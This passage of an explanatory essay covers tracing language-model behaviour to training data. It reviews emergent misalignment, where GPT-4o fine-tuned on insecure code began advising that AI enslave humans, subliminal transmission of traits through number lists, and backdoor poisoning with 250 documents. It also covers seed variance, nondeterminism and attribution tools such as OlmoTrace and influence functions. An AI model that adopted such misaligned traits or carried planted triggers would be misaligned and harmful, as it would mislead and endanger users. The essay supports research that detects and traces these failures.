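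An outsider with only the fine-tuning data could not explain these differences, because every model has the same fine-tuning data. A list of sources and proportions would not be enough either, because an outsider needs the order of the data to tell the early comments from the late ones. This is probably the best experimental argument for publishing a full pretraining corpus and the order in which the model saw it.

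In a further test, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while the model without comments never cited it. So some of the behaviour must have come from pretraining, though most evidently depended on the fine-tuning examples.

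The early comments also improved the model's choices in the dilemmas mainly when the fine-tuning responses were written in the same voice. When the team used ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the benefit disappeared. Each dataset's effect depended on the other, just as the effect of ten extra loan records depended on whether the other ten were there. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), however, comments at the end of pretraining worked at least as well as comments from the start.

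Other work supports the idea that pretraining affects the finished assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that changing what the pretraining data contain about AI improves measures of misalignment even after post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. These directions appear very early in pretraining, and researchers can still use them to steer the finished assistant. Researchers do not yet know which documents in the pretraining data produce them.

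Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their findings hold for one configuration, including one seed. It is reassuring that two different models with early comments did well on the dilemmas and three without them did badly, but it is still unclear how much a result like this could change if someone ran the training again.

### Ten runs of the same recipe

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured this for Pythia. They trained five sizes of the model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each, giving ten runs per size. They kept the data, code and settings the same and changed only the seed, which determines the starting weights and how the software groups documents into batches.

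Average test scores were nearly the same from run to run, but many individual answers differed. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two models always choose the same option and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options per question, all used equally often by each model, this means two models pick the same option about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

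Someone who reran the Pythia recipe would therefore match the published score and pass the Waterloo group's test for a reproduction, but their model would answer many questions differently from the original. If the original had given a harmful answer, the copy might well not give it. The disagreement is probably smaller between capable models, since two models that both answer correctly will agree. It should matter most for questions on which a model has low confidence.

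In two of the ten runs with 410 million weights, the training error suddenly spiked and the final scores were lower. Nothing in the data or settings distinguishes these two runs from the other eight. The team could identify them from statistics about the weights, such as their overall size, but these didn't reliably predict the final score until at least step 120,000 of 143,000. The checkpoints show how the two runs went wrong, but nobody knows why those particular random seeds led to this.

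### Eighty answers to one question

Even when the weights are fixed, a model can answer the same question in different ways. Part of the variation comes from a sampling setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should never vary. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

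Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces nondeterminism to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. A computer that kept only three digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round it to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and adding that to 1,000 would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The total depends on the order of the additions, and a language model does an enormous number of additions for every token.

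That explains how answers could differ, but not why the order would change. When a graphics chip repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results match to the last digit. Thinking Machines uses this to show that many engineers are mostly wrong to blame the chip, which does thousands of calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time.

The order of addition depends on other users, because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core of the chip can work out a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds up the results. This changes the order of addition, so the total can be slightly different. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control.

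The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may be completely different.

Thinking Machines then rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software was slower in a separate test with a smaller model, taking 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

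The experiment seems to support Kroll's view that irreproducible results come from poor engineering, at least for running a finished model. But few operators will accept that slowdown, so an investigator could have the right weights, system prompt and settings and still not get the answer that a user complained about. How often this matters is unclear. Both versions of the Feynman answer are true, since Queens is in New York City, and the experiment didn't measure how often changing the batch size turns a correct answer into a wrong one, or a refusal into help with something dangerous.

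### Insecure code and advice on enslaving humanity

Randomness limits what outsiders can learn from a training recipe. People may also understand the data correctly and still wrongly predict how the model will behave. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to say that AI should enslave humans, praise Nazi ideology and give violent advice. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The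 figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

Two control experiments help to locate the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user's request explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the responses seem to imply. Slipping flaws into someone's program looks malicious, unlike supplying them on request.

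An auditor who read the 6,000 examples before 2025 would have predicted insecure code and probably nothing else. The result surprised even researchers in the field. An auditor who found a file of unexplained security flaws in a published dataset today would have good reason to worry. Disclosure has this benefit because experiments have shown that such data are dangerous, and it wouldn't help auditors predict the next unexpected effect.

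Reading the fine-tuning dataset also doesn't show what the model had already learned. A popular explanation for why narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment is that pretraining gives a model many characters it can imitate, including malicious ones, and the fine-tuning strengthens one of these. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this by preventing fine-tuning from changing the part of the model that seems to hold such characters. This lowered a measure of broad misalignment by 0.541. Preventing changes to a random part of the same size lowered it by 0.149, so some of the improvement comes just from restricting the training. The statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.033, one-sided test), and the restricted model also became worse at portraying a villain when asked.

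*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) suggests that the effect of fine-tuning depends partly on what the model learned earlier. Its experiments used an artificial world with five subject areas, fine-tuned a model on bad responses in one area, and measured how far bad responses spread to the others. They spread further for tasks the model had previously learned well. If that holds more generally, the same fine-tuning data could affect two models quite differently, and an outsider would need to know about both the data and the model.

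*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the misalignment but finds it brittle. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on response length, which differed between the good and bad examples. Once the lengths matched, further training could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned. Someone reading the examples for their content could easily have missed the difference in length. Access to the data allowed the researchers to check it and correct the mistaken explanation.

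Betley and colleagues' percentages come from GPT-4o's ratings of answers to eight main questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. It proposes measuring eight behaviours separately, each compared with a model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data. Enough teams have now produced broad misalignment from narrow data to rule out a fluke, but how common it is and which behaviours it includes seem much less certain.

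### Number sequences from a model that likes owls

An auditor could at least have seen that the code was insecure. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe datasets that seem to contain nothing an auditor could notice but still transmit behavioural traits. They call this subliminal learning.

Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only responses made of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists and asked it in 50 ways to name its favourite animal. It picked owls 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a model without the instruction had no comparable effect.

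Lists of numbers also transmitted misalignment. The team generated the lists with a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned a normal GPT-4.1 on the rest. Almost 10% of the fine-tuned model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with under 1% for control models. Fine-tuning on the misaligned model's worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, about 8%, although the team had kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless.

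The team checked the data for hidden references by having people read the most frequent outputs, using a language model to search for clues, and putting the lists directly into a model's prompt. None of these methods reliably found any. The effect also mostly failed to appear when the two models were of different types, which suggests that the numbers did not carry a meaning any model could pick up.

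Cloud and colleagues back this up with a theorem about a "student" model that learns to imitate a "teacher". Its simplest case fits in a few lines. Suppose both start with the same weights, and some training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ<sub>T</sub>. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs, for whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ<sub>T</sub>. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

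$$\Delta_S = \alpha J^{\top} J \Delta_T$$

where α is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved the same way as the teacher, take the dot product of the two changes:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and almost always moves at least slightly towards it, whatever the inputs are about. If training increased the teacher's preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers should slightly increase the student's preference for owls too.

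The theorem covers one tiny training step from identical starting weights, while real fine-tuning takes many larger steps. It doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, or why only some animal preferences pass from teacher to student in some models. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but the owl teacher was only given an instruction in its prompt. The team therefore repeated the experiment with fine-tuned teachers, and the students still picked up the preferences.

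In this case, publishing the data alone would be nearly useless, because an outsider could download all 10,000 lists and learn nothing about owls. It would be more helpful to know which model wrote the lists, what state it was in, and whether the student started from the same weights. Developers increasingly train models on text from other models, so this history may deserve as much space in a datasheet as the contents do. Lin and colleagues left open whether a dataset written by a proprietary model counts as open. Subliminal learning gives that question practical importance, at least when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it are related.

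The experiments include a small example of how useful that history can be. Traits generally failed to pass between different models, but they did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues could not have explained this exception from the number lists alone. They could make sense of it because an OpenAI developer had mentioned in an interview that those two models share a starting point, while GPT-4.1 mini and nano don't.

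### Finding 250 documents

Sometimes the data contain a visible but very small cause. The 250 poisoned documents that Willison mentioned come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The same number worked in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

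Since the number of malicious documents stays about the same, they become harder to find as the corpus grows. Among the 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents behind Olmo 3, 250 malicious ones would be about one in 39 million. Someone who read a million random documents would have about a 97% chance of seeing no malicious ones.

A search engine for the corpus would help only an investigator who already knew the trigger or had noticed the odd behaviour it produced, because anyone else wouldn't know what to search for. An open corpus is still much better than a closed one, which outsiders couldn't search even if they knew the trigger. But public access to the data is weak evidence that the data are clean.

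### Small models, old models and artificial data

These experiments give good evidence that a particular change caused a particular effect, because the researchers held everything else as constant as they could. It is much harder to tell whether the same change would have the same effect in a commercial chatbot.

Small experiments may miss effects that appear in large models. Minder and colleagues also ran their experiment with a model of 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The early comments improved its choices in the dilemmas by only about 2 points, compared with 18 in the larger model. A team that could afford only the small version might have concluded that these pretraining data hardly matter. Emergent misalignment, too, is almost absent in weaker models and generally increases with size. Outsiders can mostly afford only small experiments. The smallest version of Olmo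 3 is 17 times the size of the largest model in the PolyPythias experiment.

The data are often artificial as well. Most research on emergent misalignment uses examples that a language model at least partly wrote. Betley and colleagues mention one team that instead used incorrect text written by people. Training on that text also produced broad misalignment, but this was closely tied to incoherent answers, so the model may have been partly broken rather than malicious. Cloud and colleagues say their prompts are simplistic compared with how companies use models. The persona experiment measures how probable the model makes each of two options in a dilemma, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A model that prefers one of two options may not act that way when it isn't offered a choice.

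The two most surprising results, on insecure code and owls, came from teams that paid to fine-tune closed OpenAI models. Both teams knew exactly what data they had added but almost nothing about the models' earlier training. They could show what made the models misbehave, but not why GPT-4o generalised so readily from bad code to bad advice, which may well depend on its pretraining. Researchers can investigate the role of pretraining properly only in open models, which may show less of this generalisation.

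Some companies now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, whereas Minder and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. They don't know whether the effects of their early comments would survive reinforcement learning. Even fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened these effects, although mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored most of the benefit.

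## Tools that search published training data for the source of an output

The experiments on Mars facts, insecure code and owls all began with a change to the training data. An outsider usually starts with a strange answer and has to find its cause among trillions of tokens. Two kinds of tool can narrow the search. Text matching finds training documents that contain the same words as the answer. It takes seconds, but it only shows that those words were in the training data. Influence estimation uses the model's weights to estimate which documents made the answer more likely. It comes closer to identifying the cause, but it needs far more computation, and its estimates often fail when someone retrains the model to check them.

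### How OlmoTrace matches text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the matching tool that Ai2 offers alongside its chatbot. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2, it covers every stage of training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It processes an answer in five steps:

1. Find every span of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching span. Spans have to start and end with whole words and can't run past the end of a sentence.
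2. Keep only the most unusual spans.
3. Retrieve up to ten passages for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine score that rewards words shared with the user's question and the answer, especially rare words.

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 prepares an index in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows. To look up a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, picks the half where the phrase would be, and repeats. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. If the whole phrase isn't in the data, the software compares it with the entries on either side of where it would be to find the longest part of its beginning that does appear. The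 software can therefore find all the longest matches with one lookup from each position in the answer.

To decide which spans are unusual, OlmoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of their tokens:

$$P(\text{span}) = \prod_i p(t_i)$$

Here p(t) is the share of all training tokens that are t, so long spans and spans with rare words get low values. The tool keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, starting with the lowest values, so it keeps 23 spans for a 458-token answer. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest spans, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

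The team timed the tool on 98 conversations, in which the answers averaged 458 tokens. The first three steps, which involve most of the computation, took about 4.5 seconds. A human expert then rated the top five documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The team later adjusted the settings using GPT-4o as the judge, and the final version scored 1.82 and 1.50. GPT-4o had rated the earlier version slightly lower than the expert did. These scores are middling, and they measure only whether a document is on topic, which is much easier to achieve than being the source of the answer.

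### What a match establishes

If Olmo states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OlmoTrace can find a web page with the same words, and the user can open it and judge whether it is reliable. The tool can also show that a supposedly original phrase in a story appears in someone's fan fiction. A long and unusual match is good evidence of copying.

Another of Liu and colleagues' examples is less convincing. Olmo solved a competition mathematics problem, and one line of its working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared verbatim in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues present the match as helping to explain how models learn arithmetic. But 210 is the correct answer, so a model that had learned to calculate could write the same line as one that had memorised it.

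Liu and colleagues warn that the retrieved documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer, or even as supporting evidence for it. Ai2 was much less cautious in its launch announcement for Olmo 3, where it promised that people could use the tool to see why the model does something. The warning seems right, because the model in the Mars experiment so easily forgot text it had been trained on.

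Some users of Olmo 3 complained that the matches were irrelevant. One had asked for a recommended programming language, and some of the matching pages shared only a stock phrase with the answer, such as "steeper learning curve". An Olmo researcher replied that the tool is meant to show the influence of training data on fragments of an answer, and that nobody can trace a whole answer to one or a few documents.

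Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, ran into the same problem when they asked Olmo 2 about vicarious trauma, which people can develop through helping trauma victims. OlmoTrace matched the words "lead to similar symptoms such as anxiety" in the answer to a passage about nicotine and caffeine.

### Moral judgements and renamed variables

Text matching can find the source of an output only where the output keeps the source's wording. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced more than 26,000 English answers that Olmo 2 gave to moral questions. Only about 3.1% of the generated tokens matched the training data. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model draws generally on many sources instead of reproducing memorised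 verdicts. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training data equally often, which supports their view.

The other figures are weaker evidence than they look. The decision is a short verdict, so it has few tokens to match, however the model reached it. The 3.1% was measured after a filter like OlmoTrace's second step had removed most of the ordinary matches, so it is a poor measure of the total overlap. Some of the matches also only repeat the question or are standard formatting. The study does show that matching reveals almost nothing about why the model decided as it did, which is the part of the answer an outsider would most want to explain.

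Farid and colleagues also looked at which stage of training the matching documents came from. For English answers, 2.8% of the matching documents came from post-training, about 50 times its share of the documents in the index. This could be because post-training has an outsized effect on moral reasoning, or only because post-training examples are written in the same explanatory style as the answers.

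In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well OlmoTrace and their own tool, HybridSourceTracker, find the source of computer code. A model may copy code but rename the variables to suit the user's program. To imitate this, the team took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and gave each frequently repeated word a 20% chance of becoming a random string. They then measured how highly each tool ranked the true source, using mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the source always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

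| Length of fragment | OlmoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

Each renamed word breaks up a span that would otherwise match, leaving short pieces that appear in many programs. Very short fragments often contain no renamed words, so OlmoTrace does better on them. HybridSourceTracker compares numerical summaries of whole fragments and then counts the small pieces they have in common, so a few renamed words affect it less.

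Renaming made exact matching less effective in this experiment but did not stop it from working. The comparison is also unfair to OlmoTrace, because the figures for HybridSourceTracker come from a test in which only half the fragments went through the renaming step. Gurioli and colleagues call their OlmoTrace experiment preliminary.

Newer tools try to search by meaning. InfiniSearch uses a language model to suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for vicarious trauma, then searches the training data for combinations of them. Ruckdeschel and colleagues split part of Olmo's answer about trauma into eleven claims and searched for each. When they ranked the results together with OlmoTrace's documents, the highest-ranked OlmoTrace document came 85th on average. The test covered only one question and used InfiniSearch's own ranking software, but the top results were at least about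 trauma. Another tool, TURF, matches descriptions of a text's features instead of its wording.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions address the causal question more directly. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find out whether particular data points had an outsized effect on their results, as the computer scientist Roger Grosse explains in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*.

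Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average error. Now let one training document z count slightly more, by an amount ε. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the error on z would rise as each weight increases, so the weights shift in the opposite direction to reduce that error. The rest of the data resist the shift. The strength of the resistance depends on H, the Hessian, a matrix that describes how steeply the average error rises as the weights move away from their best values. The two forces balance when the weights have changed by

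$$\Delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Let q be the output under investigation. The new weights change the model's error on q by about ∇L(q)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε and reversing the sign, so that a positive number means z made q more likely, gives

$$\text{influence}(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

A document has a large positive influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely, after adjusting for how much that move would worsen the model's fit to the other data. Removing one of n documents corresponds to setting ε to −1/n.

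The calculation takes a lot of computing because H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. Each training document also needs its own gradient, a list of 7 billion numbers. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, from Anthropic, described an approximation to H (EK-FAC) that made the calculation possible for models with up to 52 billion weights. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, report that simple approximations match or beat standard influence functions and run over 20 times faster.

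The formula can fail even when the arithmetic is exact, as it does for the bank's loan classifier. In the training records, income and suits always go together, so adding to one weight and taking the same amount from the other leaves the error on those records unchanged. H therefore has no inverse. Yet whether the nurse gets her loan depends on how the weight is split between the two. In practice, researchers add a small constant to H so that they can invert it, but the result then depends partly on the constant they chose.

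### Where Olmo's social reasoning comes from

In a 2024 study of procedural knowledge (knowing how to carry out a task), Ruis and colleagues estimated how much training documents influenced a model's answers to factual and reasoning questions. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues write in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026) that the study found knowledge tasks tend to rely on fewer documents, while reasoning tasks draw on a broader range. If this is right, an outsider is unlikely to trace a reasoning error to a single bad document.

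Matlin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, instead looked for broad categories of training data that influence a model. They sorted web pages and PDFs from Olmo 3's pretraining data into 576 categories by combining 24 topics with 24 formats, and sampled 5.68 million documents. They estimated how much each document influenced the 7-billion-weight model's performance on four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and of science and technology. The estimates for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the team averaged them within each category.

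SocialIQA's pattern of influence had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks, which were much more similar to one another. Performance on SocialIQA drew on literature, social life and question-and-answer pages, while performance on the others drew more on technical documentation. The most helpful category for SocialIQA was, oddly, pages about literature in the format of customer support.

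To test whether these documents mattered, the team used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget chosen text. They had the model forget either the most influential documents on a topic or random documents on the same topic, and compared the damage to its scores. The project page for the published version, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), lists the median differences:

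| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy from forgetting influential documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 percentage points |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 points |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points |

Only the SocialIQA result is clearly above zero, and for ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more harm than forgetting the selected ones. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge this and call the validation partial. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports the successful SocialIQA result but not the other three.

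Unlearning is also a weaker test than training a new model without the documents. It moves the finished weights in roughly the opposite direction from training on the documents. The team had chosen documents that seemed to move the weights in the direction that helped the benchmark, so unlearning them should lower the score somewhat almost automatically. The near-zero results for the other benchmarks therefore count against the method more than the SocialIQA result counts in its favour. The study is decent evidence that social reasoning draws on different kinds of text from the other three benchmarks, but it doesn't show why the model got a particular social question wrong.

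### Comparing what happens inside the model

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that gradients over all the weights are a poor signal, because the effect of one example is spread over billions of numbers. They instead use the model's internal activity. For each training example, they record the activity at the end of the prompt and how it would have to change to produce the first token of the response. They do the same for the bad output, then rank the training examples by how closely their records match that output's record.

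The researchers tested this method on fine-tuning data after mixing in a small number of harmful examples. With Llama 2, an open-weight model, 99.6% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were the planted ones. The figure was 42.5% for the best competing method and 5.6% for ordinary influence functions. The method was also almost perfect at finding examples with a backdoor trigger.

These results are impressive, but the score still measures similarity. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* that methods based on a model's internal activity need much less computation than gradient methods but are usually less faithful. Planted examples that resemble the bad output are probably the easiest to find. Emergent misalignment would be a harder test, because the training data is insecure code and the bad output, such as advice to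 enslave humanity, looks nothing like it.

### Removing the examples and training again

Researchers check these methods by removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining. They also use the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). Both checks can take a lot of retraining. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, to measure the effect of removing 50 examples one at a time.

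Removing the training examples that attribution methods rank highest works fairly well for planted facts. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers taught models falsehoods, such as that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. They then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each item and retrained the models. Removing examples chosen by attribution methods reduced the false answers more than removing examples chosen in simpler ways.

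It works much less well for a chatbot's general habits. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 of Ai2's examples. They picked seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

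For most behaviours, removing the highest-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not make the model use such wording less. The model also used bold just as often after the team stripped bold formatting from the training data. Refusal was the exception, since removing the highest-ranked examples reduced it, and adding them to the training data of a model otherwise trained only on coding problems brought it back.

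The methods were not simply broken. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to pick 6,000 examples to remove:

| How they chose the examples | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| No removal | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 12.2% |
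| Similar shifts in internal activity | 6.1% |
| A classifier trained on internal activity | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 0% |

The mathematically principled method did barely better than chance, while having a language model read the examples worked perfectly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of changing the data.

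Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the seven behaviours in mid-training, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced all of them except refusal, though some less strongly. If they are right, searching only the fine-tuning data would miss the source of most of these behaviours. Alternatively, the behaviour could depend on thousands of interchangeable examples, like the two batches of ten loan records. However, their model was a rough copy that gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the version Ai2 released, so the experiment is worth repeating at full scale.

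### What an outsider can do on a small budget

Anyone can use OlmoTrace for free on Ai2's website. Researchers can also send searches to the index behind it, infini-gram, as Farid and colleagues did for thousands of answers. They can check whether a document or test question was in the training data, and count how often a phrase occurs. According to Ruckdeschel and colleagues, infini-gram is the only public, searchable index of a pretraining corpus on this scale, and it was built for Olmo 2. The index takes up 22.4 terabytes, so few people could host their own copy. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) presents a lighter tool, SimpleTrace, which traced 64 passages in 7.4 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for the team's own reconstruction of OlmoTrace.

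Someone who can run a 7-billion-weight model can also compare Ai2's checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", and for some behaviours this alone made it act like their fine-tuned version. A test like this can rule out a stage of training without any retraining, but it doesn't identify a document.

An outsider can study fine-tuning data properly with a few rented processors. Rosser and Lee's influence calculation took about two hours on eight high-end processors, and they spent most of their time and money on retraining. For small datasets, their results suggest first asking a language model to read every example, then removing the suspicious ones and retraining.

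Most people still can't afford to estimate the influence of pretraining data. The Georgia Tech study used about 37,000 processor-hours, which would cost around $74,000 at the hourly rate implied by Ai2's estimate for training Olmo 3. Matlin and colleagues have released only averages for whole categories, partly to avoid exposing sensitive text. Anyone who suspects that a particular web page influenced an output would have to calculate its influence themselves.

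## Tracing Tülu 3's failures to its post-training data

Post-training datasets are small enough for outsiders to search thoroughly. Ai2 fine-tuned Tülu 3, an assistant it released in November 2024, on 939,344 prompts, a tiny collection compared with the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a series of odd failures in Tülu 3 and searched those prompts for the causes. Their paper is the clearest study so far of published data explaining a model's failures.

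Ai2 made Tülu 3 by post-training Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and published the data and checkpoints for each stage. This was unusual. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted that none of the 50 top-ranked chatbots on a popular leaderboard had released its post-training data. They collected data for one skill at a time, such as mathematics, coding or safety, and then combined the best collections. The final fine-tuning mix contains nineteen datasets.

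Each dataset has its own patterns of wording and layout, and the model can't distinguish the patterns its developers meant it to learn from the accidental ones. If the coding problems happen to use formal English, the model may learn to treat formal English as a request for code. Murray and colleagues call this "chunky" post-training because the accidental patterns come from separate chunks of data.

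### How SURF finds failures

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) only needs to send a model prompts and read its replies. A researcher describes a fault in words, such as contradicting users who are right, and supplies a large pool of short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". The search then repeats four steps:

1. Draw up to five descriptions at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Each round produces about 360 prompts.
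2. Send the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have another language model score each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts, and give each description a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that used it. The next round draws descriptions in proportion to these weights.

If formal vocabulary appears in three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 75, its weight is their sum, 245, and it will appear more often in later prompts. The team typically ran 15 searches in parallel, each for up to 20 rounds.

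To check that the failures weren't flukes, they reworded each of the top 45 prompts from a search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. The fault usually reappeared in tens of percent of the replies, except in mathematics, where SURF had found little to begin with. SURF selected these prompts because they cause trouble, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary user would see the same fault.

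### From one bad answer to a suspected trigger

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) also needs the training data. First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, almost 19 million in all for Tülu 3. Software converts each description into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, putting "informal tone" and "casual register" in the same one.

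The worked example in the paper is a request to explain mergesort, a method of sorting lists, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model gave a long answer full of code. TURF handles this in four steps:

1. One language model describes the answer in ten ways without knowing what was wrong with it, which stops it from just writing that the answer ignored instructions. A second model, which does know, picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure.
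2. For each of the three, the software finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that those responses answered and counts how many belong to each group. In this case 847 mentioned a programming concept, 312 mentioned Python and 3 were in Korean.
4. It checks which groups the failing prompt belongs to and reports the one with the highest count. The request mentions a programming concept but not Python, so the programming concept is the suspected trigger.

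The suggested explanation is that the model was trained on so many programming questions answered with code that it writes code even when the user forbids it.

These counts measure how many code-heavy responses followed a programming question, or P(feature | behaviour). A model learns something closer to P(behaviour | feature), which is how often a programming question leads to code. Most of the code-heavy responses presumably answer prompts in English, so "the query is in English" could score nearly 1,000 without triggering code. Someone therefore still has to check each possible trigger that TURF identifies.

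### Formal words, invented results and one-word answers

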